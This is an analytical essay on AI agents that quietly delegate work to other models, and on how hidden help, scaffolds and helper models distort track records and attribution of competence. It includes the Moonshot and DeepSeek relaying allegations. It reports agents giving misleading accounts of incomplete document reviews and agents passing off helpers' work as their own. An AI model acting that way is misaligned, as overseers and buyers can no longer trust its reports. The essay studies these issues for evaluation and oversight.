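# Undisclosed delegation by AI agents and the attribution of competence

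## What does it mean for an AI agent to delegate work quietly?

An AI agent is software that uses a trained AI model to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents send part of their work to a different model and use what it returns. This is common and often useful. It becomes *undisclosed delegation* when the people who rely on the agent's current or past results do not know about it. They then credit the agent with work that another system did, and may expect the same performance where that system is unavailable.

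Suppose a payments company buys a coding agent to maintain its software because the seller reports that the agent fixed 90 of 100 bugs in a trial. The agent fixed 60 routine bugs itself and sent the 40 hard ones to another firm's stronger model, which returned working fixes for 30. The agent submitted those as well, and the seller left the other model out of its summary. The company then installs the agent on an internal network with no outside connections, where it fixes the routine bugs but few of the hard ones. All 90 fixes in the trial were real, but the company had treated the agent's *track record* (the past results from which others predict what it can do) as a measure of its *unaided ability* (how well it performs when it can reach no other model).

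The case is invented, but the mechanism is commercially available. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a tool that lets a cheaper Claude model get advice from a more expensive one during a task. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku, the small model, scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 41.2% with advice from the larger Opus. Anthropic published both scores, but a buyer who saw only the second and took it for Haiku's own would credit Haiku with more than twice what it scores alone.

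### Following one request

A *model* is a trained AI system that turns an input into an output, such as a specific version of Claude, GPT or Kimi. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. An *agent* is a model and its scaffold working on a task. Researchers have not agreed on a definition beyond that. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to propose one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. They looked instead for four properties: the system works with little human oversight, pursues high-level goals through several steps, uses tools to change its environment, and handles loosely specified tasks.

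A user of the coding agent types "fix the failing payment test". The scaffold adds its standing instructions, the relevant files and a list of tools, and sends the bundle to an *endpoint*, the network address at which a provider sells access to a named model. The provider runs a model on the bundle and returns its output, perhaps a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back. This loop can run many times before the user sees an answer. A *helper model* is any model, other than the agent's own, that does part of the work credited to the agent. The provider can use one behind the endpoint, the vendor can design one into the product, or the agent can call one as a tool inside the loop.

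The provider of an endpoint controls which model runs, and the customer sees only the output. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies *model substitution*, in which a provider answers with a different model from the one it advertises. In the paper's notation, P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the advertised model gives output y to input x, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the endpoint does. The two match on every input customers send if the provider is honest, but differ on at least some under substitution. The replacement may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a compressed copy of the advertised model that stores its numbers at lower precision. The obvious motive is to save money, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama is much cheaper to run than the 405-billion-parameter version. The definition also covers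 a provider that reroutes requests only to relieve an overloaded server.

The vendor decides which model endpoints a product calls, and customers can seldom identify them from the product's name. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine explicitly let the customer choose among providers. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. Customers often have little evidence to check which model was used. The survey found detailed action traces for ten products, but for twelve it found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hits a rate limit. The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the products, so some vendors may log more than they advertise.

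An agent can itself delegate work while carrying out a task. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving agents a tool called call_model, which takes the name of a model from a pool of eleven, a description of a subtask and a spending limit. The helper model sees only that description, not the earlier conversation, and returns its answer to the agent, which carries on. Agents could make up to ten calls per task and decided for themselves when to make them. When they were given only a list of model names, they averaged 0.41 calls per task on GAIA, a set of general research questions, and 0.02 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. How much an agent delegates evidently depends a good deal on the kind of work.

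In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues varied what the agents could learn about the pool. The share of calls that went to the best-suited model ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%, but the average quality of the finished work barely changed. This is an early sign that someone who looks only at scores can miss a large change in which models got the work.

Developers now train models to delegate. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes training a model to split long research tasks among separate agent instances, which return condensed results. If those instances are copies of the same model, they add working memory and parallel effort, but the ability still comes from one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Copies therefore don't count as helper models when attributing competence.

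### Who can see the handover

Delegation can be disclosed to some parties and not to others. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the technical documentation for the product described above, provides an example. The cheaper model, known as the executor, emits an empty call. Anthropic's servers then pass the full transcript of the task to the advisor model and return its advice to the executor, which continues. All of this normally happens inside a single request. The developer who sent the request receives a usage record that names the advisor and counts its tokens (the units of text in which providers bill), although the headline totals cover only the executor. When the advisor is the newest Opus model, the advice arrives encrypted, so the developer knows which model helped but cannot read what it contributed. The developer's customers learn none of this unless the developer tells them.

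*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes a case in which agent A gives a task to B, which passes part of it to C. B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client, and A usually has no agreement with C that would entitle it to ask. A vendor may leave the delegation undisclosed to protect a commercial secret, or because it never thought to mention it. The definition requires no intent to deceive, and a client's prediction goes wrong in the same way whether the omission was a lie or an oversight.

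Some providers tell users when a different model answers. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic by default reruns it on a less capable model, shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Other handovers begin before users are notified. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reproduces what appears to be a company statement that its security checks were already rerouting some people's requests and that notifications for them were still to come. A forum post is weak evidence for the details, but this one illustrates how a handover can go undisclosed for a time without anyone planning to conceal it.

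### Upward and downward

In *upward delegation*, the helper is stronger than the model that gets the credit, so that model's track record overstates its unaided ability, as in the payments case. The size of the overstatement depends on the gap between the two models. Haiku gained 21.5 percentage points from Opus on BrowseComp, while Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, gained 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has an interest in these results. In the Sonnet comparison, the solo runs used extended reasoning and the advised runs did not, so the 2.7 points don't isolate the effect of the advice. The Haiku comparison kept that setting fixed across 1,266 problems, with one attempt at each. The two tests also measure different skills, so the difference in gains is only a rough guide to the effect of the gap between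 models.

A strong helper does not have to write much. The advisor typically produces 400 to 700 tokens of advice, and the executor writes everything the user sees. When Haiku is the executor, a reader could correctly identify it as the author of an answer and still be wrong about where the decisive idea came from.

*Downward delegation* sends work to a weaker or cheaper model. It is a standard way to save money when done openly, with a large model planning the job and small ones doing the routine parts. Doing it without notice cheats the buyer, who pays for one model and gets another. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a test by CISPA, a German security research centre, of "Gemini-2.5" as sold by unofficial resellers. The resold service scored 37% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, against 83.82% through Google's own endpoint. Downward delegation also distorts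 track records, because a researcher who benchmarks Gemini through such a reseller will publish a score far below what the real model achieves.

Delegation to a stronger or a weaker model can happen at different places in the chain. Providers can save money by delegating to a weaker model, yet Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of silently relaying customers' requests to Claude. The direction also has to be judged for each subtask, because the same helper can be stronger than the delegating model on one and weaker on the next. In Gao and colleagues' profile of Claude Opus 4.7, the model ranked second of ten at complying with a given business's policies and fifth of eleven at keeping track of a long dialogue. The first ranking rests on only 11 tasks, so the exact places mean little.

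### Distillation and borrowed foundations

Two other practices also put one developer's work inside another's product, and people often confuse them with delegation in public debate. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate answers collected from a "teacher" model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to covert distillation by competitors but calls the method legitimate, and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. After training, the student answers without the teacher, because whatever it learned is stored in its own weights.

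The other practice is to further train a model that someone else built. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, did this with its coding model Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team compared candidate base models on coding knowledge and other measures and chose Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters. They trained it further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts realistic programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good solutions. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the model's origin only after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, but that figure doesn't show how much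 of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi K2.5.

Cursor's customers had reason to complain that it was late to disclose which model Composer 2 was built on, but Composer 2 does not send their bugs to Moonshot to be fixed. A simple way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the other company cuts off all contact tomorrow. A distilled model would perform as before, as would a model built on weights that its developer holds, but an agent that had been sending its hard problems to a helper would immediately get worse. Composer 2's past scores remain a fair guide to what it can do because the same weights will produce its next answer.

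The test depends on who holds the weights. Most products in the AI Agent Index rent their main model through an endpoint and stop working if the provider withdraws access, so they are built on another firm's model without possessing it. Delegation can also turn into distillation, because a company that saves its helper's answers can train its own model on them and later do without the helper. A track record that spans the change mixes results from two different systems under one name.

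### What each party needs to know

An evaluator, such as a testing institute or benchmark developer, needs to know which system produced a score. Often the evaluator wants to measure a model's unaided ability, to predict what it will do where no helper is available. Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure a stated combination, such as Haiku with Opus advising. Both are sensible measurements if they are labelled correctly. Anthropic advises developers to test Sonnet alone, Sonnet with an Opus advisor, and Opus alone, which separates the contributions. Even a clearly labelled handover needs attention, because a test of Fable 5 on a topic that triggers the safeguards partly measures Opus 4.8.

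Clients mostly want the job done, and many will not care which model did it as long as the same arrangement continues. The payments company would have had no complaint about competence if it had left the agent connected to the outside helper. But it would have wanted to know whether the helper's owner could raise the price or withdraw access, and whether the company's source code was going to a firm it had never heard of. A contract term that permits outside models and names them might satisfy such a client, but an evaluator would still not know how many of the 40 hard bugs the agent could have fixed alone.

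Overseers are the people who answer for what the agent does, such as a company's security team or a regulator. They need to know which systems acted, in what order and on whose authority, even when every result was good. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as of work, and they warn that opaque handovers make it hard to tell incompetence from malice. They propose that an agent delegating a subtask grant only the access rights the subtask requires. An overseer cannot check that the agent followed this rule, or revoke the access, without knowing that the helper exists. The agent's own account may not be enough, so they propose signed reports along the chain, similar to what engineers call attestation. In the payments case, the security team would want to know about all 40 requests sent outside the company, including the ten that produced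 nothing usable and so did not affect the agent's score.

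## What can a track record show about an agent's own ability?

The payments company took 90 fixes out of 100 as a fact about the agent. Whether that was correct depends on what counts as part of the agent, and there are three sensible ways to define that.

In the narrowest sense, an agent's *own ability* is what its model can do unaided in a stated scaffold. The model needs a scaffold because it cannot open a file or run a test without one. The payments agent's score in this sense was 60, and this is the score that predicts how well it will work on a closed network or after the helper's owner withdraws access.

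A wider reading of an agent's own ability covers the whole system as sold, including the model, the scaffold and every other component the vendor agrees to keep running. Ability in this sense predicts what a customer will get as long as the vendor supplies the same configuration. The payments agent scores 90 if the contract includes the outside model and 60 if it doesn't, but the company couldn't tell from the seller's summary which score applied.

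The widest reading of an agent's ability counts everything the agent can reach, including endpoints, websites and other agents that don't appear in any contract. A security team needs this reading to know the most an agent could do from inside its network. A prediction based on this reading holds for one environment at one time, and fails elsewhere unless the same resources are available.

The readings can differ even when a vendor hides nothing. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) examines Leni, a business-analysis agent that Dastidar's company sells. Leni solved 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, against 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that does most of its work. The 11-point gap is approximate because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard, not a rerun under the same conditions. Dastidar attributes 9.5 of the points to scaffolding and prompting. The other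 1.5 points, or six tasks, came from a loop in which ordinary software recalculates the spreadsheet and a small specialist model compares the result with the instructions. When Opus did the comparing itself, the loop corrected only two tasks, so a model a fraction of Opus's size added something Opus did not. Leni's customers can still rely on the higher figure if the product stays the same, but someone choosing a base model cannot.

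### Credit for another's competence

Philosophers have debated a similar boundary in the theory of knowledge. Ernest Sosa holds that a belief is knowledge when its correctness is attributable to a competence the believer exercised in appropriate conditions. John Greco holds that people deserve credit for a true belief when their own reliable faculties are the most salient part of the explanation for it. Both views separate skill from luck, much as we credit a professional basketball player for making a long shot but not a novice who makes one by luck.

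Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, objects that much knowledge comes from other people. In her example, Morris arrives at a station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident of the city, directs him correctly. Lackey argues that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that the passer-by's ability explains why he is right.

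A coding agent that forwards a hard bug to a stronger model resembles Morris, who asks a passer-by for directions. The client gets a good fix and Morris gets good directions, but neither success is much evidence of what would have happened with nobody to ask. In Lackey's variation, Morris does exactly the same thing but asks a passer-by who confuses the Sears Tower with another building, so he ends up with a false belief. Evaluators can run a similar test by keeping the agent fixed, changing the helper, and checking whether the results change. If they change a lot, the record describes the pair and cannot be attributed to the agent.

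Sosa and Greco reply that credit can be shared, as when a quarterback throws a touchdown pass and a teammate catches it. Greco holds that a person still deserves credit even when others contribute outstandingly, as long as the person's own abilities are appropriately involved. Lackey answers that Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team but has no idea whether the receiver is well placed. She allows some credit to a person who researches a doctor's credentials before asking for advice. Her main objection to the credit theory is that a standard loose enough to credit Morris also credits people who are right by luck, while a standard strict enough to exclude them also excludes Morris.

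Any standard that credits an agent for every bug it forwards would give the same credit to a ten-line script that forwards everything. Shared credit reasonably describes the system as sold, but it doesn't measure what the model can do alone. The philosophers ask what a person deserves for past success, whereas a buyer wants to predict future success. A fair division of credit for 30 forwarded bugs doesn't show how many of the next 30 the agent could fix by itself.

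Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, make the best case for counting a helper as part of the agent. They argue that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook he always carries. They say Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street in the same sense as someone who remembers it. They allow that another person could play the notebook's role, given a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. By the same reasoning, a helper model that is always available for hard requests could count as part of the agent.

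They also consider the objection that real cognitive abilities are the ones we can take anywhere. They grant that this portable core is interesting in its own right, but reply that what matters is *reliable coupling*, meaning that the resource is generally there when needed. Consulting a guidebook once would not be enough. They also accept that removing the external part lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of a brain would. This fairly describes the payments company's closed network. Their argument therefore supports counting a helper as part of the system sold when the connection is dependable, but a client who does not know the helper exists cannot judge whether the connection is dependable.

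### Is delegating well an ability of its own?

A vendor could answer that dividing a job, choosing who does each part and checking the results is skilled work, and that an agent deserves credit for doing it well. Several experiments support this. *AOrchestra* (2026) tests a system in which a main agent divides a task among worker agents and combines their answers. In one comparison, the workers always ran on Gemini-3-Flash. Accuracy was 80.00% when the main agent also ran on Gemini-3-Flash and 56.97% when it ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Since the workers stayed the same, the 23-point difference comes from the main agent's model.

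Developers can train this skill. Accuracy in the same system reached 68.48% with fine-tuning for the main agent's job. *AgentOrch* (2026) describes training five models to plan a complete workflow before running it, including which tools to call and how to pass data between them. Training raised the workflows' accuracy by an average of 12.18 percentage points, taking the better of two training methods for each model. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) presents a small model trained to distribute work among tools and stronger models. On τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of steps and still outscored an agent that used GPT-5 for every step.

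But a score reflects the skill only in combination with a particular set of workers. A reader who mistook 56.97% for Qwen3-8B's unaided ability would rank it above Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 49.09% in an ordinary loop without workers. The setup with Qwen3-8B in charge also cost about five times as much per task, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work.

Skill at delegating also does not guarantee an accurate account of the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares six models in five document-review scenarios, with 20 runs for each combination of model, scenario and instruction. One instruction required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and the other prohibited it. The delegating agents covered more of the reading, but reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. An overseer who trusts an agent because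 it manages subagents well could still get a false account of their work.

### How far a scaffold moves the score

Even if an evaluator removes every helper to measure the model alone, the score will still depend on the scaffold, and controlled studies give different estimates of how much.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On Level 2 questions, the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

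That gap, the largest in the study, excludes attempts affected by a technical fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct runs also used a different web tool and had no text editor, so some of the difference may be due to the tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty attempts excluded, this held for the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of the three. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points at that level.

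*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger difference on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun a published paper's code and report a result. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in an open-source scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The 95% intervals are wide because there are so few tasks, but they do not overlap (36% to 66% and 83% to 99%).

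GPT-5.4's trouble in CORE-Agent doesn't show that the scaffold is bad, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in it and did slightly worse in Anthropic's own Claude Code, at 92.3%. Judging by the logs, GPT-5.4 may have struggled partly because it took 56% of its answers from images of figures in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the models, reading a figure worked well after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time as a fallback when it had not. Results on individual tasks can also differ when the overall scores are equal. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

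In an extreme case, an agent's score comes almost entirely from its scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench, which tests whether an agent can collect trade records from a simulated service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading rows. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, paged through the results, removed duplicates and submitted the data, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The scoring also checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were true, so invented records earned 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones.

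These faults are the two halves of the paper's "double confound", and each hides the other. Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on one task with the old and a new scaffold, five times each, and scored every run by the old and a new method. In the old scaffold all seven models submitted identical data, so the new scoring could not distinguish them. The new scaffold left the decisions to the models, and the new scoring compared their records with the true ones. The scores separated fully, from 0 to 1, only with both changes. Even then, a zero could have a mundane cause. In a related test, Llama-3.3-70B collected most of the rows when the scaffold handled the mechanics, but submitted an empty file when it had to do everything.

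Under the paper's rule for interpreting scores, a score supports a claim about a model only if that model makes the decisions the claim is about. If the scaffold makes them, the evaluator can either give those decisions back to the model or relabel the score as a result for the whole system. The rule extends to helper models, because when a helper works out how to fix a bug, the model that gets the credit did not make the decision the coding test is supposed to measure.

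Other evidence suggests that scaffolds hardly matter. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) paired three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific fields and analysed more than 25,000 runs. Of the variance that the study's statistical model explained, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the scaffold for 1.5%. These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. The two scaffolds, ReAct and a structured tool-calling loop, are similar, whereas the models ranged from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

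Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ordering when they ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%, and one model's score changed by as much as 26.7 points. This is weaker evidence than the 25,000 runs because they had only 15 tasks per combination and the differences were not statistically significant. Together, the studies indicate that similar scaffolds can be nearly interchangeable but different ones may not be, and a buyer who sees only a score cannot tell which situation applies.

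### Why results alone cannot identify ability

Evaluators can deal with scaffold effects by naming the scaffold and testing a second one. Undisclosed delegation is harder, because the evaluator doesn't know that there is anything to name. Suppose an agent solves a fraction *a* of its tasks unaided. It sends a randomly chosen share *d* of them to a helper, which solves a fraction *h* of what it receives. The score that others see is then

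score = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dh*

With *a* = 0.40, *h* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.60, the agent's own work contributes 0.16 and the helper's contributes 0.54, for a score of 0.70. An honest agent that solves 70% of tasks and delegates nothing gets the same score. If both lose access to outside models, the honest agent stays at 0.70 and the other drops to 0.40. Many other combinations also give 0.70:

| Unaided success (*a*) | Helper success (*h*) | Share delegated (*d*) | Score seen | Score without the helper |
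|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | none | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The last row is a case of downward delegation, in which the agent would do better without its helper.

A longer record does not solve the problem. If the tasks are all equally hard, every agent in the table passes each one with probability 0.70. With ten thousand results, we could estimate the 0.70 very precisely but would learn nothing more about *a*. Knowing how good the helper is adds only a little. If *h* is 0.90, *a* could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

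Because real tasks vary in difficulty, the pattern of failures carries some information. An agent that delegates at random may solve some very hard tasks through its helper and fail easier ones that it kept. To recognise this, an observer would already need to know how the agent's failures are distributed when it works unaided. That distribution can change with the scaffold. In the CORE-Bench results, the same model failed different tasks in different scaffolds with no change in its overall score.

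An agent can score much higher by delegating selectively than by delegating at random. Suppose it delegates exactly the tasks it would fail, and the helper still solves 90% of them. The score becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, or 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.94. The agent still delegates 60% of the work, but the helper gets no tasks that the agent could have done itself. The same formula applies to the payments case, where the agent fixes 60 bugs itself and a less effective helper fixes 75% of the other 40, for a total of 90. A helper success rate below 90% is probably more realistic, because bugs that one model can't fix are often hard for another.

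To choose this precisely, an agent must recognise what it cannot do. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A coding agent can sometimes make up for this by running the software's tests and forwarding whatever fails. The 0.94 is therefore an upper limit, which agents may come close to in work with quick, reliable checks but will often fall short of elsewhere.

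Selective delegation also biases the agent's score when the client has a list of the delegated tasks and scores the agent only on the rest. This method gives the correct score of 40% if delegation is random. But an agent that selects perfectly keeps only tasks it can do, so it scores 100%. The client still doesn't know how the agent would have done on the tasks it delegated.

The formula assumes that only one model works on each task, which is not true when one model advises another. When Opus advises Haiku through Anthropic's tool, nobody can divide the successes into Haiku's and Opus's, because many may have needed both models. Anthropic knows Haiku's solo score only because it ran Haiku alone.

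### What hidden help does to honest records

Vendors profit from a good record, so they have a reason to use help that buyers cannot see. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar incentive among managers in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Employers in his *career-concerns* model want to know how talented a manager is, but they see only results. In simplified form,

*y* = *θ* + *e* + *ε*

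where *y* is the result, *θ* is talent, *e* is effort that the employers cannot observe and *ε* is luck. Employers work out how much effort to expect, subtract it from the result and treat the remainder as evidence of talent. On average they are not fooled. The manager must make the effort anyway, because a manager who slacked off would get worse results and look less talented. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the original and found that its results remain qualitatively the same.

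Suppose the hidden input is delegation instead of effort, and buyers expect undisclosed helpers to add 30 points to an agent's score, as in the example above. They will then take a record of 70 to mean an ability of 40. This is accurate for a vendor that delegates, but an honest vendor whose agent scored 70 unaided loses 30 points for help it never used. It can accept the loss or start delegating too. If buyers think half of the vendors with a record of 70 delegate, their best estimate is 55, which is 15 points too low for the honest vendors' agents and 15 too high for the others.

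Unpredictable variation in hidden help also makes each result less informative about an agent's ability. In Holmström's model, employers average their prior belief with the latest result, giving the result less weight if it is noisy. Suppose buyers' uncertainty about an agent's ability has a variance of 100, and luck adds a variance of 25 to the results. A new result gets a weight of 100/125, or 0.8. If hidden help adds another 75, the weight falls to 100/200, or 0.5. An honest newcomer would then need a longer run of good results to change buyers' minds.

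The model fits AI vendors quite well, because their sales depend on reputation and buyers usually see results without seeing how the vendor produced them. Hidden help can also be cheap. Anthropic reports that Haiku with an Opus advisor costs 85% less per task than Sonnet alone, although its score is 29% lower. Holmström found that the incentive to impress fades as employers learn a manager's true talent, but persists if talent keeps changing. AI vendors replace their models so often that buyers may never finish learning about one before the next arrives.

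The model also fits less well because Holmström assumes that managers know no more about their own talent than employers do. A vendor can switch off the helper and test its agent in private, so it may know that an agent scoring 70 with help scores only 40 alone, while its customers do not. That makes the market more like one for used cars, where sellers know about faults that buyers cannot see. Some vendors may delegate only to save money, not to impress customers, and others may not know that a supplier is delegating. The model also describes an incentive and is not evidence that buyers of AI already discount every record.

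In the model, hidden effort adds the same amount whatever the manager's talent, so employers can correct for it by subtracting a constant. But delegation helps weak agents most. With a helper that solves 90% of tasks, agents with unaided abilities of 0.40 and 0.70 score 0.70 and 0.82 if each delegates a random 60% of its tasks. If both delegate only the tasks they would fail, they score 0.94 and 0.97. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 12 in the first case and 3 in the second, and subtracting the same amount from every score does not restore it.

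In Holmström's model, employers see only results. Buyers of AI can ask for more, such as a warranty on future results or an isolated test, in which the agent has no helper to call. An honest vendor whose agent scores 70 unaided has little reason to refuse such a test, but a vendor whose agent would drop from 70 to 40 without help has good reason to.

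## Have companies served one model's work under another's name?

In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. It made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. If Anthropic is right, some customers who thought they were judging Kimi or DeepSeek were judging Claude. Researchers have also tested resellers of well-known models and found signs that several delivered something else.

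### The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek

According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, the vast majority to Opus models. Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot's whole distillation campaign. The relaying and the distillation overlap, because Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed conversations for training, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 23 million exchanges began with a customer's request.

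At the ten-day rate, Moonshot would have relayed about 2.8 million requests from the start of May to the end of July, or 12% of the 23 million. The true number could be much lower or higher, since Anthropic presents the ten days as a single instance and does not say whether they were typical.

Press accounts often conflate the figures. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a Chinese financial news story, gives the 23 million figure alongside the claim that Kimi users received Claude's replies, and omits the 300,000. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims They Route Requests*, describes the 23 million as user inputs that Moonshot sent to Claude. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, distinguishes the figures but writes that all seven labs in Anthropic's report had relayed customer requests.

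Anthropic accuses only Moonshot and DeepSeek of answering customers with Claude. Alibaba ran by far the largest distillation campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges, but Anthropic does not allege that Alibaba's customers received Claude's answers. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude to make training data. This gave customers grounds for a privacy complaint, but Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi served them Claude's answers.

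Anthropic doesn't say how many requests DeepSeek relayed. Its figure of more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July covers the whole distillation campaign. It says the affected customers were using a DeepSeek model through another company's coding scaffold, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified these scaffolds, tagged the users, and relayed requests from some of them to Opus. A programmer comparing DeepSeek with Claude in Claude Code could therefore have received Claude's answers in both cases.

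How much this distorted anyone's opinion of Kimi or DeepSeek depends on the share of requests that each company relayed to Claude. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that nobody can judge the companies' dependence on Claude without that share, which Anthropic does not give. If Moonshot relayed 1% of Kimi's requests, Claude's help could have raised Kimi's overall success rate by at most one percentage point. But Moonshot may have relayed requests mainly from particular customers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. A customer whose requests all went to Claude would have learned nothing about Kimi, even if the overall share was small.

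The relaying also exposed customers' data to Anthropic, an American company, when they had chosen a Chinese supplier. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer used Kimi to build an internal system for a large state-owned enterprise, and the requests contained code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies. In another, DeepSeek relayed requests from an IT operator handling data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, including credentials for a government database.

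### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic runs Claude, so it can see the requests Claude receives and the answers it returns. It cannot see a Kimi customer's screen, and it does not explain how it established that Moonshot displayed Claude's answers. A follow-up message in which the customer responds to Claude's previous answer could be a sign, but Anthropic does not say whether it relied on such messages.

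The evidence that customers were not told is weaker. Anthropic writes that Moonshot forwarded the requests "silently", but also that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. It first states that DeepSeek did not inform customers, then says they were "likely" unaware. A notice buried in the terms of service would matter in a legal dispute, but most customers would still be mistaken about which model was answering.

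Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek. 钛媒体's *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), a hostile opinion piece, objects that all the counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring and that no third party has checked them. It connects the accusations to Anthropic's commercial interests, including its confidential filing in June to sell shares to the public. The accusations may still be true, and Anthropic's account is specific enough for both companies to rebut from their own records. But outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the logs. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeats the claims as allegations and does not independently confirm them.

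Neither company has given a substantive reply in the available coverage. According to 林, Bloomberg reported on 11 September that Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. Stan wrote on 22 September that neither had commented publicly. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company facing a regulator has good reason to say little whether or not the accusation is true.

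That regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which licenses AI services and controls the transfer of data abroad. It opened an inquiry into both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stan, the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report before focusing on these two, and had questioned staff at both. As of 22 September, the inquiry was open and the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

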